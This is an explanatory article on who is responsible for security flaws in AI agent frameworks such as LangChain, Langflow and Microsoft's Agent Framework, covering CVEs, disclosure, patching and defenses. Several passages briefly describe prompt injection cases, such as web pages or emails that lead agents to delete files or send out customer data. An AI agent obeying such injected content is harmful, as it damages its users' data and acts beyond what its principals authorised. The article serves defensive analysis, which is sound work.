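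| Prompt injection by itself | A web page that persuades an agent to delete files with a tool the developer gave it |
| Flaws that appear only with non-default settings | An attack through a saved FAISS index, which needs `allow_dangerous_deserialization` |
| Deprecated functions and archived repositories | Another way around PALChain's blocklist |
| Examples and templates | The `eval()` calculator in LangChain's guide to tools |

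Prompt injection counts "only when it is the delivery mechanism for exploiting an actual vulnerability" in LangChain's code. LangGrinch would qualify, because the missing escape was in langchain-core.

Under two of these rules, LangChain wouldn't treat the calculator example as a flaw, and once a developer copies it, it becomes the developer's own code.

The general argument for such exclusions is sound. Maintainers, unlike the developer, can't see where an application's data comes from, such as whether a prompt template comes from a file the developer wrote or a web form a stranger filled in. Maintainers can't ban dangerous tools either, since an agent that tidies a folder has to delete files.

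Langflow goes further, because its users want it to run code. Langflow's *Security* calls the product a "code execution platform" and makes the operator responsible for isolating customers from one another. It describes the product's access controls as "designed for usability, not security enforcement". According to Langflow's *Block custom components*, any ordinary user on a shared server can run Python on it, which is "expected behavior of the custom-component feature, not a defect".

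Microsoft calls the security of Agent Framework, AutoGen's successor, "a shared responsibility". Microsoft supplies the building blocks, and developers must validate inputs, secure data flow and configure tools. By default, the framework runs every tool without asking the user. In a code comment, Microsoft adds that the framework passes messages on "without validation or sanitization". Microsoft also limits what users should expect of AutoGen Studio by describing it as a research prototype.

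### What researchers answer

Researchers generally accept that some features have to run code, but they object to leaving security to people who may not know they need to do anything. Most users keep the defaults, so if a framework ships with a dangerous default, most installations will run with it. In *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (2026), Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity of VulnCheck say they suspect that many new Langflow users skip the security advice, though they didn't measure this.

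Even if the developer has read a warning, it also does little to secure values that the model supplies at run time, such as a city or a file path. Microsoft's security researchers make this case against frameworks, including Microsoft's. They say that in the Semantic Kernel flaws, the model worked as designed and the fault lay in how the framework and its tools trusted the model's output.

Without a repair in the framework, each application's owner has to find and fix the problem separately, and many application makers don't answer reports. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) describes prompt injection flaws in agents that handle email, which were reported to 67 vendors. All four framework makers acknowledged the problem, but only 18 of the 63 application makers did. The flaws were still unfixed when the study appeared, although 16 had CVE identifiers.

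### When a warning existed and the flaw still got a CVE

In several cases, maintainers had warned users about a danger, and someone later recorded it as a vulnerability anyway. These cases don't all support the same answer about whether the framework or the application is responsible for security.

Semantic Kernel's filter (CVE-2026-26030) is the clearest case for the researchers, because Microsoft's own default function did what its documentation warned developers against.

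Langflow's automatic login is nearly as clear a case. Langflow warned about the setting in its code and drafted a security policy that advised users of versions before 1.5.0 to upgrade because of it. But the setting stayed on by default, so users who upgraded to 1.5.0 would still have had the problem. IBM later gave the resulting vulnerability its own CVE.

PALChain is a stronger example for the maintainers' view that the application is responsible for security, because developers had to install a separate package and disregard a plain warning to use it. Anyone who then connected it to a public website had the facts available and made a poor decision. But LangChain had also supplied a blocklist that seemed to make PALChain safer.

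LangChain's maintainers fixed a flaw in its text templates that they could have left to developers. A template such as "Dear {name}" has a placeholder for a value, but the affected versions also accepted placeholders like `{customer.name}`, which reach inside an object. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1518*, an application was safe if its developer wrote the templates and users supplied only the values. LangChain still changed the framework to accept only simple names. Few developers probably needed the longer form, so the change caused little disruption.

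Langflow's developers had called the old behavior of custom components "not a defect", but they no longer seem to think it a good default. A newer edition of *Block custom components* says that from version 1.13.2, by default, only a superuser can create components or edit their code, and that the change also applies to existing installations when they upgrade.

Langflow operators who want stricter control can disable custom components. IBM's *Security Bulletin* describes flaws that let a logged-in user run code even when custom components were disabled, because one component lacked a check that the others had. Operators who used the setting had followed Langflow's recommendation, and only Langflow's developers could make the setting work.

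A CVE doesn't settle who was at fault. Sunkavally considered four of Langflow's 2024 records questionable because they seemed to describe intended behavior. But VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws now includes one from that year, CVE-2024-37014, so intended behavior can evidently still do harm. Some records are false. In *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, Constantin (2026) reports that the security company JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of 55 vulnerabilities published from a single GitHub repository.

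The maintainers' later actions are better evidence. They changed the code or the default in each of these cases except PALChain, where they lengthened the blocklist and eventually retired the package. It is fair to leave a danger to developers if they can recognise it in their own code, but nothing in the hotel finder developer's code would have revealed it.

Even people working on a framework can find the boundary hard to describe. In April, *docs* (Kennedy, 2026) proposed two threat models for LangChain, drafted by AI agents. Threat models are documents that set out which attacks a project guards against and which it leaves to users. One of the two listed the "core" set of loadable classes as the correct choice for untrusted data, but LangChain's current reference page labels that set unsafe for such data.

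### Reporting flaws in 2026

LangChain has changed its terms for outside researchers several times. In 2024, it offered bounties for flaws reported in its main packages. Reports about langchain-experimental did not qualify for payment and would be "marked as interesting or waste of time". LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of February 2026 still included rewards for widely used open-source projects, but the December program on Intigriti offers none.

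That program had received 190 reports and accepted 25 by early December. It had paid $13,250, presumably before the bounties ended. The low acceptance rate could reflect weak reports, duplicates, the exclusions or reports still awaiting a decision.

In February, LangChain refused all AI-generated reports. It now accepts those that someone has checked by hand and supported with a working demonstration. The experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, may help explain such changes. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's lead developer, describes how invented reports led the project to end its bounty on 1 February 2026. Later reports were mostly accurate but still arrived in large numbers. Many described ordinary bugs with no effect on security, and people running the same tools often sent the same finding. Each report can take hours or days to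 assess.

When maintainers don't answer, researchers must choose between waiting and publishing an unfixed flaw. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, reported a code-injection flaw to Langflow on 18 July 2025. It asked for updates in September and October, then published the flaw unfixed on 9 January 2026, 175 days after reporting it (Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow eval_custom_component_code Eval Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026)). Judging by its description, this is CVE-2026-0769, which an attacker used against one of VulnCheck's decoy servers in June.

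Keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready may also protect users less than it used to. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. A fix that appears in an open-source project's public code before its release is such a clue, and Langflow's 2025 fix was public for 26 days before it was released.

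### Immature code or closer inspection

Before 2026, VulnCheck knew of one Langflow flaw that attackers had used. By mid-August, it listed 11 more. Poor engineering could explain the increase, but so could more people searching for flaws.

The rise in reported flaws isn't peculiar to agent frameworks. Public disclosures for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, according to Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*. Old and well-funded products show the same increase:

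| Software | Increase in published flaws |
|---|---|
| Chrome | 563% |
| VMware | 181% |
| Apache | 170% |
| Mozilla | 157% |

*The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) is the source of these figures, which cover the year to mid-May. Chrome's code can't have become more than six times worse in a year, so most of the rise in its reported flaws must come from better searching or from changes in how companies publish flaws. The Next Web reports that Oracle repaired 1,449 flaws in July, up from 309 a year earlier. Microsoft credited AI for its record 622 repairs in July.

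Using AI to find these flaws could also make them look more serious. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's analysts found flaws discovered with AI more likely to allow remote code execution. Published records probably still understate how much AI has found. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its effort to secure important software with AI, but only 126 had been published as CVEs when Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* appeared.

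VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found evidence of attacks on only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Langflow accounts for seven of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck first saw exploited in the first half of 2026, a large share for one product.

Closer inspection can explain why the counts rose without showing that the code was good to begin with. Several kinds of evidence would help separate the two explanations:

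- **The age of each flaw when somebody finds it.** Old flaws suggest that inspection has improved, and a steady supply of new ones suggests that developers keep making mistakes. LangGrinch was two and a half years old, while Semantic Kernel's lambda filters had existed for about eight months. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found that flaws in the libraries used by language model projects took a median of 56.2 months to surface, against 39 months for Python packages generally. This suggests a backlog of unexamined code, but in the libraries beneath the frameworks.
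- **The same search repeated on each release.** If a fixed tool with a fixed budget finds fewer flaws in each new version, the code is improving, whatever the number of CVEs does. The studies of many frameworks tested one version at a time.
- **The overlap between independent searches.** If one team finds 12 flaws, another finds 10 and they share 6, a rough estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. If they share only 2, the estimate is 60. Teams tend to look in the same obvious places, which makes the estimate too low.
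- **Mistakes that return after a repair.** More searching can reveal an incomplete fix, but it doesn't cause one.

Nobody appears to have collected the second and third kinds systematically for agent frameworks, but the cases include many examples of the fourth. LangChain checked the filter keys in one LangGraph package but left the same error in a neighbouring package for six weeks, and Langflow's developers needed several attempts to close automatic login. The most likely explanation is that much of the rise in 2026 came from closer inspection of immature code.

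### Whether owners install the repairs

A repaired framework protects only the applications that use the new version. Figures on how quickly owners upgrade agent frameworks are scarce.

Indirect evidence suggests that many owners are slow to upgrade. Reiter and colleagues found hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers still online, and recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks on their own decoys through three flaws, including CVE-2025-3248, which Langflow had patched in March 2025. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) warned on 29 May of attacks on a different flaw, for which a patch had been available since December. Attackers would have little reason to keep trying old flaws if nearly everyone had upgraded.

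AI coding tools may make this worse by starting new projects on old versions. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) tested ten models and found that the library versions they named lagged by a median of 9 to 31 months, depending on the model. At least nine of the ten often chose the same vulnerable releases of the common Python libraries Django, Requests and Flask. Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem, but a separate program that checks each version against a list of known flaws can.

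Upgrading can also cause problems. The LangGrinch fix included breaking changes, and Langflow 1.13.0 could cause lockouts. Hendrix and Faler describe November outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations that may have come from rushed patching. Cyata says most companies can't quickly tell where they run agents or which versions they have. It has an interest in saying so because it sells software for finding out, but owners do need to know they have a library before they can upgrade it.

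### Who can do which part of the work

Some defenses are available to only one of the three groups:

| Task | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Insert values safely into the queries and filters that the framework builds | Maintainers |
| Check the login at every server address | Maintainers |
| Ship safe defaults, and offer the model only the intended functions | Maintainers |
| Decide which tools an agent needs and which actions require approval | Developer |
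| Keep strangers' text out of templates and system instructions | Developer |
| Isolate the process and limit its credentials and network access | Operator |
| Install repairs and replace stolen keys | Operator |

Maintainers could also take over some of the security work they now leave to developers. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described FIDES, an optional part of Agent Framework that labels each piece of content by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. The labels travel with the content, and the framework checks them before every tool call. If an agent reads a stranger's web page and then tries to email a customer list, the framework can block the email regardless of how the page influenced the model. This check resembles the rule NVIDIA's team proposed in 2023, and it belongs in the framework because the framework handles both the content and the tool calls. Developers have to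 turn FIDES on, so it doesn't protect applications that keep the default settings.

Microsoft advises developers to check the range as well as the type of the arguments a model passes to a tool. A tool that orders pizzas should accept only quantities from, say, 1 to 20. Developers should also require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or sending email.

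Operators should plan for the other two groups' mistakes. LangChain advises them to assume that an agent may do anything its credentials allow. If the pizza agent's database account can read the menu and add orders but can't delete anything, neither a model error nor an attacker can erase the customer list through it. A container keeps the agent away from other programs' files. Network rules that let the agent contact only the model provider and the payment service make stolen keys harder to send out.

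For tools like AutoGen Studio, Microsoft also recommends a reverse proxy, a separate server that receives every request first and can require a login for all of them. That login would have protected the addresses that Langflow's and AutoGen Studio's own checks missed, as long as nobody could reach the tools except through the proxy.

Operators have to check what each protection covers. Langflow's sandbox setting isolates only the components that run code supplied while a flow is in use. The code of custom components still runs in the main server process, so an operator who relied on the sandbox alone would remain exposed.

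Official guidance divides the work in much the same way. In its Secure by Design guidance, first published in 2023, CISA asks software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security and ship products with safe defaults. This supports the researchers' position, though it fits IBM and Microsoft better than a small volunteer project. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, uses its list for language models to advise application developers to validate a model's output before passing it to other software and to give agents only the tools and permissions they need.

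CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog addresses the operator's share of responsibility for security by setting deadlines for federal agencies. CISA added Langflow's public-flow flaw, CVE-2026-33017, on 25 March 2026 and gave agencies until 8 April to act. Attacks had begun within a day of the advisory, so an agency that waited until the deadline would have relied on its network limits and isolation for about three weeks.
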